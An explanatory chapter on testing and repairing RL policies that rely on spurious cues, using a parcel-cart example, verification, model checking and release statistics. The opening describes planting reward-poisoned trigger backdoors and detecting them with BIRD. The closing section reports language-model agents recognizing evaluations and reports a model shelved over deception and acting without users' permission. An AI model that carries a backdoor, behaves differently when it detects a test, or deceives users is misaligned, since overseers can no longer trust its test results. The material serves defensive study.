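Sometimes an attacker plants a spurious correlation deliberately. During training, the attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the agent's observations and gives a high false reward whenever the agent responds with a harmful action. The policy then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. An ordinary search is unlikely to find it, because the trigger never appears in the normal task and the number of possible patterns is enormous.

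The method that Chen, Guo and colleagues published in 2023 as *BIRD* uses the policy's value network, which estimates future reward. Because the attacker's false rewards shaped that network too, its estimates should rise when the trigger appears. BIRD therefore searches for a small, compact change to the observations that makes the estimates as high as possible for the actions the policy then takes. It adds this change to the observations in the normal task and measures the true reward:

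$$\phi = \frac{\text{reward with the change} - \text{reward without it}}{\text{largest possible difference in reward}}$$

If a game's score falls from 600 to 30 and the largest possible difference is 600, φ is −0.95. BIRD reports a backdoor when φ is −0.9 or lower. For a clean policy, the change should help or make little difference.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on nine attacks, using five backdoored and five clean policies for each. They report F1 scores, calculated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of backdoored policies detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of backdoored policies missed. BIRD scored 1.000 in a cooperative game with several agents. It scored 0.909 in Qbert, an Atari game, meaning it found all five backdoored policies and raised one false alarm. In a two-player game where the trigger was a sequence of movements by the opponent, it scored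 0.667, the same as if it had flagged all ten policies as backdoored.

BIRD can also repair a policy by resetting the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger, then retraining with the trigger present and the true rewards. In Space Invaders, the backdoored policies scored 610 normally and 19 with the trigger. After the repair, they scored 529 normally and 543 with the trigger. Retraining in the normal game alone left the score with the trigger at 21, because nothing in that game discourages the harmful response.

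The method requires the value network, which a supplier may not provide, and an attacker could supply a clean one instead. Its threshold assumes that the policies are well trained, and Chen and colleagues recommend a different one for weaker policies. The method also seems unlikely to find ordinary spurious correlations. The colour-reading cart's value network predicts success for every parcel, whatever the colour of its sticker, so no colour would raise the estimate enough to stand out.

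## Proving properties of the policy

A search that finds no failures leaves many situations untested, and the policy may fail in one of them. A proof covers every situation in a precisely described set. A tester worried about a cue could try to prove that the cue never changes the policy's action, or that the policy stays safe whatever value the cue takes.

Let $c$ be the cue and $x$ everything else the policy observes. The policy is invariant to the cue if

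$$\pi(x, c) = \pi(x, c') \quad \text{for every } x, c \text{ and } c'$$

A safety property describes what happens over a whole run. If the symbol ◇ means "at some point in the run" and $p$ is the highest acceptable probability, the policy keeps the property regardless of the cue when

$$P^\pi(\Diamond\, \text{unsafe} \mid do(c = v)) \le p \quad \text{for every value } v$$

A policy can be invariant to a cue, and so not rely on it at all, yet still violate a safety property, which rules out one kind of damage. For example, a cart that takes every parcel to bay A is invariant to the sticker's colour but misdelivers three-quarters of the parcels. Conversely, a cart that passes a pillar on the left when the sticker is red, and on the right otherwise, is not invariant but may still deliver every parcel correctly.

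### Checking every input of the parcel cart

Suppose the parcel cart observes only its position, the code and the sticker's colour. With 125 positions, four codes and four colours, the policy has 2,000 possible inputs. A program can compute the policy's action for each input and check that, for each of the 500 combinations of position and code, the action is the same for all four colours.

The aisle splits at a main junction, with bays A and B to the left and C and D to the right. Each side then has its own junction. The table shows the colour-reading cart's actions for two of the groups.

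| Position and code | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | All the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight aisle, code A | Forward | Forward | Forward | Forward | Yes |
| Main junction, code A | Left | Left | Right | Right | No |

This cart fails the check in 12 groups, one for each code at each of the three junctions. The code-reading cart passes in all 500 groups, which proves that colour never affects its actions. Random testing is less reliable even with the same number of tests. If a cart misused the colour on one of the 2,000 inputs, 2,000 random draws would miss that input 37% of the time.

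The check never runs the cart, so it needs no model of the warehouse. But it works only if the policy uses only the listed inputs. A cart that remembered the sticker from the loading point could pass the check and still go to the wrong bay. For such a cart, each input must also include the contents of its memory.

### Features that matter in some states

Invariance is too strict when the policy needs the feature in some states. In Gajcin and Dusparic's traffic task, for example, a good policy has to respond to the vehicle ahead, except at a red light, where it should stop whatever that vehicle does. The tester can therefore limit the condition to a set $D$ of states in which the feature should not matter:

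$$\pi(x, c) = \pi(x, c') \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } c, c'$$

For the medical system that confused arm pain with heart attacks, $D$ would contain the heart-attack patients. Someone who understands the task has to choose $D$. If $D$ is too large, good policies fail the check, and if $D$ is too small, the check can miss the states where the policy relies on the cue.

### Networks with too many inputs to list

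A program can't list every input of a robot whose sensors return continuous readings. A network verifier works on the network's equations instead. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define its task as deciding whether

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

A verifier checks whether any input $x$ to the network $N$ satisfies both $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$, where $P$ describes the inputs of interest and $Q$ describes an unwanted output. If no such $x$ exists, the network never produces that output on inputs that satisfy $P$. To check invariance to a cue, a tester can give the verifier two copies of the network. $P$ then requires their inputs to match in everything except the cue, and $Q$ requires their actions to differ.

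Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and examined the five best on one, Particle World. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs on which each agent would act unsafely. In another comparison, the same agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%, so 100 trials could easily pass without a collision.

This kind of verification is NP-complete, so its running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Corsi and colleagues say it isn't clear how to verify large language models at all.

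A verifier can find an unsafe input but doesn't offer a safer action. A shield checks each action as the agent runs and replaces any that would break a stated rule. In Particle World, a shield prevented all collisions but made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, even though it replaced only 5% to 11% of their actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore divide the possible inputs into regions, prove which regions are safe, and run the shield only in the others.

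A shield could stop the colour-reading cart from entering the wrong bay, but it would have to read the code to identify that bay. The cart would also still rely on colour.

### Model checking a policy together with its task

Whether a whole run is safe depends on the task as well as the policy, because each action affects what the policy observes next. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability of an event from a complete description of the task and the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies it to trained policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities.

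Their program starts from the task's initial state, asks the policy for its action probabilities, and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state until it has found all the states the policy can reach. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

$T$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. In one example, an agent at position A chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. "Down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

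The tester then writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In the logic PCTL, $P_{\le 0.05}(\Diamond\, \text{collision})$ means that the probability of ever colliding is at most 5%. Another operator, U for "until", can express that an agent must reach its goal without first entering an unsafe state. The program Storm computes the probability. As *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains, Storm analyzes the whole chain with only a small numerical error, while simulation estimates the probability from sampled runs.

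In a simplified version of Freeway, Gross and Spieker found that a trained agent had a 70% chance of crossing the road. In a climbing game, the probability of eventually colliding with an object was 1. An earlier method, which followed only the policy's most likely action in each state, gave a probability of 0 for the same policy. It took 146 seconds instead of 1,313 but left out the less likely actions that led to collisions. The property had no time limit, so even a small chance of collision at each step could add up to certainty. For a release decision, a probability over a fixed number of steps is often more useful.

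For the parcel cart, the result depends heavily on how the model assigns stickers. The table gives the probability that a parcel goes to the wrong bay, ignoring jammed wheels.

| How the model assigns stickers | Colour-reading cart | Code-reading cart |
|---|---|---|
| By code, as in training | 0 | 0 |
| By code, with 10% mismatched | 0.10 | 0 |
| At random, regardless of code | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always the worst colour for the cart | 1 | 0 |

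With the training rule, Storm would correctly prove that the colour-reading cart never goes to the wrong bay, but the proof would be no more useful than a search in a simulator where every sticker matches its code. To cover every colour, the tester can leave the choice of sticker open in the model and have Storm compute the highest probability of going to the wrong bay over all possible choices, as in the last row.

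### How large a task can be

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the method to a policy that maintains three bridges over 20 years with a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The trained policy can reach only some of those states, so the chain used to check for bridge failure had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking it took 51 seconds on a modest computer. The probability that a bridge would fail was 3.55% under the trained policy, although the best possible policy would have kept it at zero. The model's deterioration rates are artificial, so these figures don't describe real bridges.

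The policy's network had four layers of 512 neurons, but the number of states limits this method more than the size of the network does, because the program only runs the network to get actions and never analyses its equations. Each additional two-valued feature can double the number of states. The method also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory, and it is far from able to handle a policy that reads raw video or a long conversation.

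Gross's tool, also called COOL-MC, can test a cue by changing what the policy observes without changing the task. In the bridge task, the budget is renewed every four years. When the tool always showed the policy the same year of this cycle, the probability of running out of money ranged from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 200,000, depending on the year shown. The policy clearly used the year, which is sensible, and misreading it did little harm by this measure. These checks took 30 to 42 minutes each, compared with less than a minute for the unaltered policy.

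A tester could do the same with the parcel cart by showing it a red sticker on every parcel. The colour-reading cart would take them all to bay A, and the model checker would report that three-quarters went to the wrong bay.

### An optimal policy that may still rely on a cue

Proving that a policy performs well doesn't rule out that it relies on spurious correlations. For example, Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy on a model of sepsis treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy's verified survival probability was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in that model. The lowest is 0.633.

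To see which input features the policy used, Gross removed them one at a time, verifying the policy again after each removal, and separately shuffled their values. The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours ranked as the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may simply continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This would resemble the imitation-learning policies that repeated their previous action.

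A less worrying explanation is that the policy may use the previous dose only to recognize groups of similar patients. Each clinical state in the model represents one such group, and the policy always receives the same 47 numbers for that state. Either way, the model contains only the combinations of dose and condition in its 716 clinical states. The survival figure therefore doesn't show how the policy would treat patients with other combinations, and a new hospital with different dosing habits might have many such patients.

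Uncertain probabilities are easier to handle than combinations missing from the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm's support for models that give a range for each probability. If the share of mismatched stickers could be from 0% to 2%, the worst case for the colour-reading cart is a 2% chance of misdelivering each parcel. Storm can find this worst case only if the model includes mismatched stickers.

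### Asking what a change would do

PCTL has no way to ask what would happen if the tester changed the policy or set a feature. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, add these questions in a logic called PCFTL. Its main operator is

$$I_{@t}.P_{\ge p}(\phi)$$

The formula means that the event φ would have a probability of at least $p$ if someone had made the change $I$ $t$ steps ago. If $t$ is 0, the change happens now and the formula describes an intervention. If $t$ is greater than 0, the formula describes a counterfactual, which is how a run that has already happened would have gone with the change. Another operator compares the probabilities under two changes.

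The difference matters when luck affects the result. Suppose the colour-reading cart has just taken a parcel to the wrong bay without its wheel jamming. A code-reading cart starting afresh would deliver the parcel with probability 0.99. The counterfactual changes only the policy and keeps the luck of the original run, so the code-reading cart would certainly have delivered the parcel, provided the choice of bay does not affect whether the wheel jams.

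To do this, Kazemi and Paoletti rewrite the task so that each new state is a fixed function of the old state, the action and some random numbers. They then infer which random numbers could have produced the observed run. Several sets of numbers usually fit the run, so the answer partly depends on how they chose to represent the randomness.

They tested the logic on four MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid to reach a goal, unlock a door or fetch an object. In each task, they compared a policy trained for 10 million steps with one trained for 200 steps. The property required the agent to finish within 50 steps with a probability of at least 0.9. The well-trained policy satisfied it in every task. Switching to the undertrained policy, either at the start or 10 steps into the run, made the property fail every time. Each check took at most 125 simulated runs.

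These verdicts come from statistical tests, so they are not proofs. The settings allowed a 20% chance of accepting a policy whose true probability of success was 0.88 or lower, which is too lenient for most release decisions. The large gap in training also made the comparison easy. A tester could also use PCFTL to check what happens under an intervention on a feature, such as do(colour = red), but the MiniGrid experiments only switched policies.

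### Model checking a simplified graph

For tasks with continuous states, a tester can group similar states and check the resulting, much smaller graph. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. They build the graph from recorded runs using CAPS, a method that also describes each group in words. From the same runs, they estimate the probability of moving between groups, and they use the model checker Storm to search for paths that violate a safety property.

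If Storm finds no violations, the next step is a deliberate search for them, called falsification. The search program runs the policy from recorded states with high estimated risk. When a state is too similar to others in the records, the program alters it to reach situations that the records cover poorly.

Le and colleagues tried this on two navigation tasks and a simulation of insulin dosing, and ran the search even where Storm had found violations. Storm found 5 to 11 violations in each task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 in the Maze task and 86 in Navigation2. In insulin dosing, DRLFuzz, a competing method, found the most violations (100), but they were much closer to the recorded data. The search counts a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, so some of the violations it found may not be real accidents.

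The paper gives a probabilistic guarantee that the method will miss a violation with a probability of at most δ. It depends on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group marked as high-risk.
- The learned risk estimate is within a fixed distance of the true risk for every state and action.
- The measure of unfamiliarity recognizes situations outside the records, except with probability δ.

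The experiments give reason to doubt the assumption about the graph. The graph preserved the policy's action in over 83% of groups in Navigation2, but in only 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing. The proof outline also doesn't account for the limited number of episodes, and a search can miss a violation because it runs out of them. The guarantee therefore applies to an idealized version of the method, and δ is not a measured error rate for the three tasks.

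In a second experiment, Le and colleagues added a shield that switched to a safer policy when the estimated risk was high. Storm then found no violations in the graph for either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Le and colleagues accept that a clean result doesn't prove the policy safe. The violations Storm does find can also be false, although they treat these as certain. Grouping states can create paths that don't exist. For example, if one group includes both sides of a wall, a path through the graph can enter on one side and leave on the other. The tester should therefore replay each violation in the original task.

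Grouping can also hide a cue. If the groups for the parcel cart ignore sticker colour and every recorded sticker matches its code, both carts have the same graph.

### Stating the property without naming the cue

Even with a perfect model, a proof about the wrong feature can fail to reveal a spurious correlation. For example, if a cart follows the sticker's shape, a correct proof that colour doesn't affect its behaviour would not reveal the dependence on shape.

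A tester can avoid guessing the cue by listing the features that should matter. For the parcel cart, these are its position and the code. The property to prove is that the policy takes the same action for any two inputs with the same position and code, whatever else differs between them. This covers colour, shape and every other feature in the model, including those nobody suspected.

The broader property takes more work to check. If the cart observes ten more features with two possible values each, the program has to examine 2,048,000 inputs in 500 groups of 4,096. That is still quick for a small policy, but 30 such features would make more than two trillion inputs. The tester would then need a network verifier or a policy simple enough to analyse directly, such as a small decision tree. The proof covers only the features the tester included in the model. If the cart's camera can see the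 sticker's shape but the tester left it out of the model, the cart could pass the check and still follow the shape.

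## Deciding whether the policy is ready

Most policies are too large to verify completely, so a team usually decides whether to release one based on a limited number of tests. It needs to estimate how often the policy could fail in use and how much harm the failures would do. Before seeing the results, the team should set the highest failure rate it will accept. Otherwise, it may be tempted to choose a limit that the policy meets.

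### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester gives the parcel cart 300 parcels with mismatched stickers, and the cart takes every one to the right bay. If the cart's true error rate on such parcels is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate on mismatched parcels is below about 1%, which means that a cart with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. For any large number of trials n without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

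The tester should count only deliveries to the wrong bay as failures, and replace any trial in which the cart jams before it reaches a bay. Even if a cart always reads the code, its wheels jam on about three of 300 deliveries, so a rule that counted jams as failures would reject it 95% of the time.

A few errors don't make the test useless, but they raise the limit or the number of trials needed:

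| Errors | Limit on the error rate after 300 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials, sees one error and then continues to 473 gives the cart two chances to pass. A cart with a true error rate of 1% would pass this extended test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

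The trials also have to be as varied as the parcels in deployment. If the policy always responds to the same parcel in the same way, testing that parcel 300 times is no better than testing it once. Four codes and four colours make 12 mismatched pairs, so each pair gets 25 of the 300 trials. If a pair produces no errors in 25 trials, its error rate could still be as high as about 11%, so a pair that matters more than the others needs a larger test of its own.

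To estimate the effect in deployment, the tester multiplies the limit by the share of cases that will be mismatched. If 10% of parcels have the wrong sticker, mismatches add failures on at most about

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of all parcels. At 100 parcels a day, that is one extra wrong delivery every ten days at most, on average. The estimate depends on the share as much as on the test. If a new supplier sent the wrong sticker for every parcel, the limit would return to 1%.

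### Testing many cues

A tester may also run a statistical test on each cue to see whether it affects the policy at all. If 20 cues have no effect and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, provided the tests are independent. The same is true of 20 daily checks after release. Lowering the rate for each test to 0.25% keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent, but makes real effects easier to miss.

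Another option is to keep the 5% false-alarm rate and repeat the test with new trials for any cue that fails. A harmless cue then has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 cues is 4.9%. However, a harmful cue must also fail both tests to be caught. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second test should use more trials than the first.

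If the team requires 300 error-free trials for every cue, it doesn't need to correct for the number of cues to avoid releasing a bad policy. A policy with a 1% error rate on just one cue still has to pass that cue's test, and has a 5% chance of doing so. However, this requirement rejects more good policies as the number of cues grows. With 20 cues, a policy must complete 6,000 trials without an error, and one with an error rate of only 0.01% would fail 45% of the time. Allowing a few errors in a larger number of trials would reject fewer good policies.

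### Frequency, severity and reversibility

The same error rate can be acceptable for one kind of case and far too high for another. Suppose the cart handles 36,500 parcels a year and has passed the 300-trial test. Of these parcels, 10% are ordinary ones with the wrong sticker, and one in 10,000 contains corrosive chemicals and has the wrong sticker. The costs are invented.

| Parcel with the wrong sticker | Parcels per year | Wrong deliveries per year, at most | Cost of each | Cost per year, at most |
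|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,650 | 36.5 | $5 | $183 |
| Corrosive chemical | 3.65 | 0.0365 | $100,000 | $3,650 |

Chemical parcels account for nearly all of the possible cost, although the cart carries fewer than four a year. Bringing their possible cost down to that of the ordinary parcels would take about 6,000 chemical-parcel trials without a failure. It would be much cheaper to have a person carry the chemicals and use the cart for everything else.

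Average cost also leaves out whether a mistake can be undone, as when a worker moves a parcel to the right bay, or is irreversible, like a serious injury. Monitoring after release can stop a reversible mistake from being repeated many times, but it may come too late for an irreversible one. The team should therefore set a separate limit on the chance of any irreversible accident across all copies of the policy combined. One cart might cause such an accident less than once in 27 years, while 100 warehouses with one such cart each could see three or four a year.

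Some developers already use tests that can stop a policy from being deployed. OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use GPT-6 Astra internally. In September 2026 it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. However, Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* lists the reasons as deception and acting without users' permission, and doesn't mention a spurious correlation.

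### Repair by training on the cases that matter

If the cart fails, retraining it with a few wrongly stickered parcels among thousands of matching ones may do little. The matching parcels may strengthen its reliance on stickers, much as a shared feature strengthened an earlier preference in Brown and Young's mazes. When two successive goals shared a feature, their order also affected what the agents preferred, so a second round of training doesn't simply overwrite the first.

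Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to make training concentrate on the informative cases. They call an unintended goal that usually calls for the same behaviour as the true one a proxy goal. A policy's regret in a level θ is the gap between the best possible expected return there and its own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

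Ordinary training maximizes the average return. If one training parcel in 1,000 has the wrong sticker, the colour-reading cart's average is only about 0.001 below the best possible, and training may stop before it corrects so small a loss. On a mismatched parcel, however, the cart's regret is 0.99. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$$

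In practice, a second program called the adversary keeps choosing levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those levels. A cart that followed stickers would soon train mostly on mismatched parcels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the two objectives allow different outcomes. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops within ε of the best result. Let α be the share of training levels where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the return by more than C, and β the share of such levels in deployment. On all other levels, pursuing the proxy goal doesn't reduce the return. If α is no larger than ε, training to maximize average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal and loses more than βC in deployment. Here βC is frequency multiplied by severity, the same product used in the release decision.

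Minimax-regret training rules this out. A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If training stops when the maximum regret is within ε of zero, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of those levels at deployment. The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't observe everything that distinguishes the levels.

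They tested the idea in three maze tasks. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents in the corner and chest tasks pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of levels separated it from the intended goal. In the dish task, 1% was enough, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. No single percentage seems to be safe for every task.

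All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit levels, worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. However, this required a program that calculated the best possible return exactly, which can't be done in most real tasks. The usual substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In the chest task, agents rarely did well in levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low. The adversary therefore passed over those levels, and the agents did worse than with ordinary training.

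The method's main attraction is that nobody has to name the cue. But it requires levels where the cue and the true goal don't coincide, and a correct reward in those levels. If every simulated sticker matches its code, neither a search program nor an adversary that can only repeat existing levels can help.

### Repair by removing demonstrations

For a policy that learned from demonstrations, the fault may lie in a particular group of recordings. *CUPID* estimates how much each demonstration ξ contributes to the policy's success. The program runs the policy $m$ times and gives each run τ a return $R$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates how strongly the demonstration encouraged the actions in each run, written $I(\tau, \xi)$, and calculates

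$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\tau_i)\, I(\tau_i, \xi)$$

Suppose a demonstration has an influence of 0.2 on a successful run, and 0.6 and 0.4 on two failed runs. Its score is (0.2 − 0.6 − 0.4)/3 ≈ −0.27, so it is a candidate for removal. The program estimates influence from the network's gradients instead of retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn. Estimating influence for a whole dataset still takes about as much computing as training the policy once.

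On the bookshelf task, where the robot's technique depended on the background colour, this picked out the white-background demonstrations of pulling a book straight out. Retraining on the rebalanced set raised success from 44% to 84%. A competing method, which compared the situations in successful and failed runs, identified the stacked book instead of the background as the cause of failure. Methods that kept the most consistent demonstrations barely helped, because they tended to keep the straight pulls.

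The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 runs before the repair and 21 of 25 after it. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the repaired policy's success rate is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. Four failures in 25 runs would also be too many for most uses. The test kept the white background, so it doesn't show how the repaired robot would behave in front of other colours.

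### Retesting with new variations

A repair can teach a policy to pass the test without removing its reliance on the cue. Suppose the team retrains the cart on stickers whose colour doesn't match their code, but prints them on glossy paper, while the matching stickers are matt. The cart could learn to read the code on glossy stickers and still follow the colour on matt ones. It would pass another test with the glossy stickers, then fail when a supplier sent matt stickers in the wrong colours.

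The team should therefore divide the variations before it starts the repair. It might use glossy stickers in four colours for retraining, and save matt stickers, new colours and different lighting for the retest. If the cart fails the retest and the team uses those failures for another repair, the team needs new variations for the next test.

Fresh trials matter even when they test the same kind of variation. Suppose a team tries five repairs that each leave a 1% error rate, gives each repaired cart 300 trials, and releases one that makes no errors. Each cart has about a 5% chance of making no errors, but there is a 22% chance that at least one of the five will make none. The team can choose a cart this way, but should give it 300 new trials before release.

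The retest also has to cover situations the policy handled well before. Task scrubbing, for example, made the π₀.₅ robot policy less successful in ordinary trials. The retest should also report results for each situation, because an average can hide those where a repair failed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some of their trained agents found it in certain positions but not others.

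### Cues and conditions missing from the tests

The 1% limit applies only to the mismatch that the tester created, not to a cue that nobody listed, and the change that exposes such a cue may be invisible. In another *CUPID* experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf by sliding or lifting it. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding, and the trained robot always slid the bin. When the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot couldn't see, the robot failed every time. Retraining on demonstrations selected with *CUPID* raised success to 84–88%, but the researchers had created the change themselves and already had failed runs to learn from.

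An error limit measured in a simulator may not hold in the real warehouse. Simulated stickers might have even colours, for example, while real ones reflect the warehouse lamps and make the code next to them hard to read. The team can check for such differences with a smaller number of real trials. If the policy handles sixty mismatched parcels in the warehouse without an error, that would limit its error rate there to about 5%. This limit is much weaker than the simulated one, but it doesn't depend on the simulator being accurate.

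### Goals that neither training nor testing can separate

Sometimes the problem is that nobody can tell which behaviour is correct in the cases that matter. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave a formal account of this as goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective U and another objective Ũ if, in every training distribution σ, both have the same optimal policies:

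$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every training distribution } \sigma$$

They prove that if the two objectives call for very different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues Ũ there.

One example is a model trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. More tests labeled by the same engineer would not reveal which one the model learned, because a model that predicts the engineer's labels would agree with every one.

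The proof assumes that training may produce any agent that acts optimally in all the training distributions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others. For example, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The proof therefore shows that training could produce the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Testing can still be useful. The parcel cart could have learned to sort by codes or by stickers, and 20 relabelled parcels are enough to find out which, because the tester can make the code and sticker disagree and knows which bay is right. For the code-checking model, the team would need to plant faults itself, find a more reliable way to check the code, or get evidence from inside the model.

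### Models that recognize a test

A language-model agent may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files, and behave differently because of them. These signs are a cue like any other, except that they are present in every trial and absent in deployment. A test record with no harmful behavior may therefore show only how the agent acts when it sees them.

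OpenAI says this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra reveal about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

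Recognizing a test doesn't prove that an agent changes its behaviour, but it makes the results weaker evidence about deployment. Suppose an agent recognizes 41% of 300 trials and would behave well in those however it behaves in deployment. Only the other 177 trials are then evidence about deployment, and if none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.7% instead of 1%. If the agent also recognizes some tests without showing it, the tester doesn't know how many trials to count and can't calculate the limit.

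A tester can treat signs that a task is a test as a suspected cue and run the same task with and without them, as Yang and colleagues did with their web-index tag. Tasks taken from records of real use are a good starting point because they contain fewer signs to remove. If the agent behaves worse without the signs, the team should base its decision on the trials without them. If its behavior doesn't change, the agent may be ignoring the signs, or it may still recognize the test from something the tester failed to remove.
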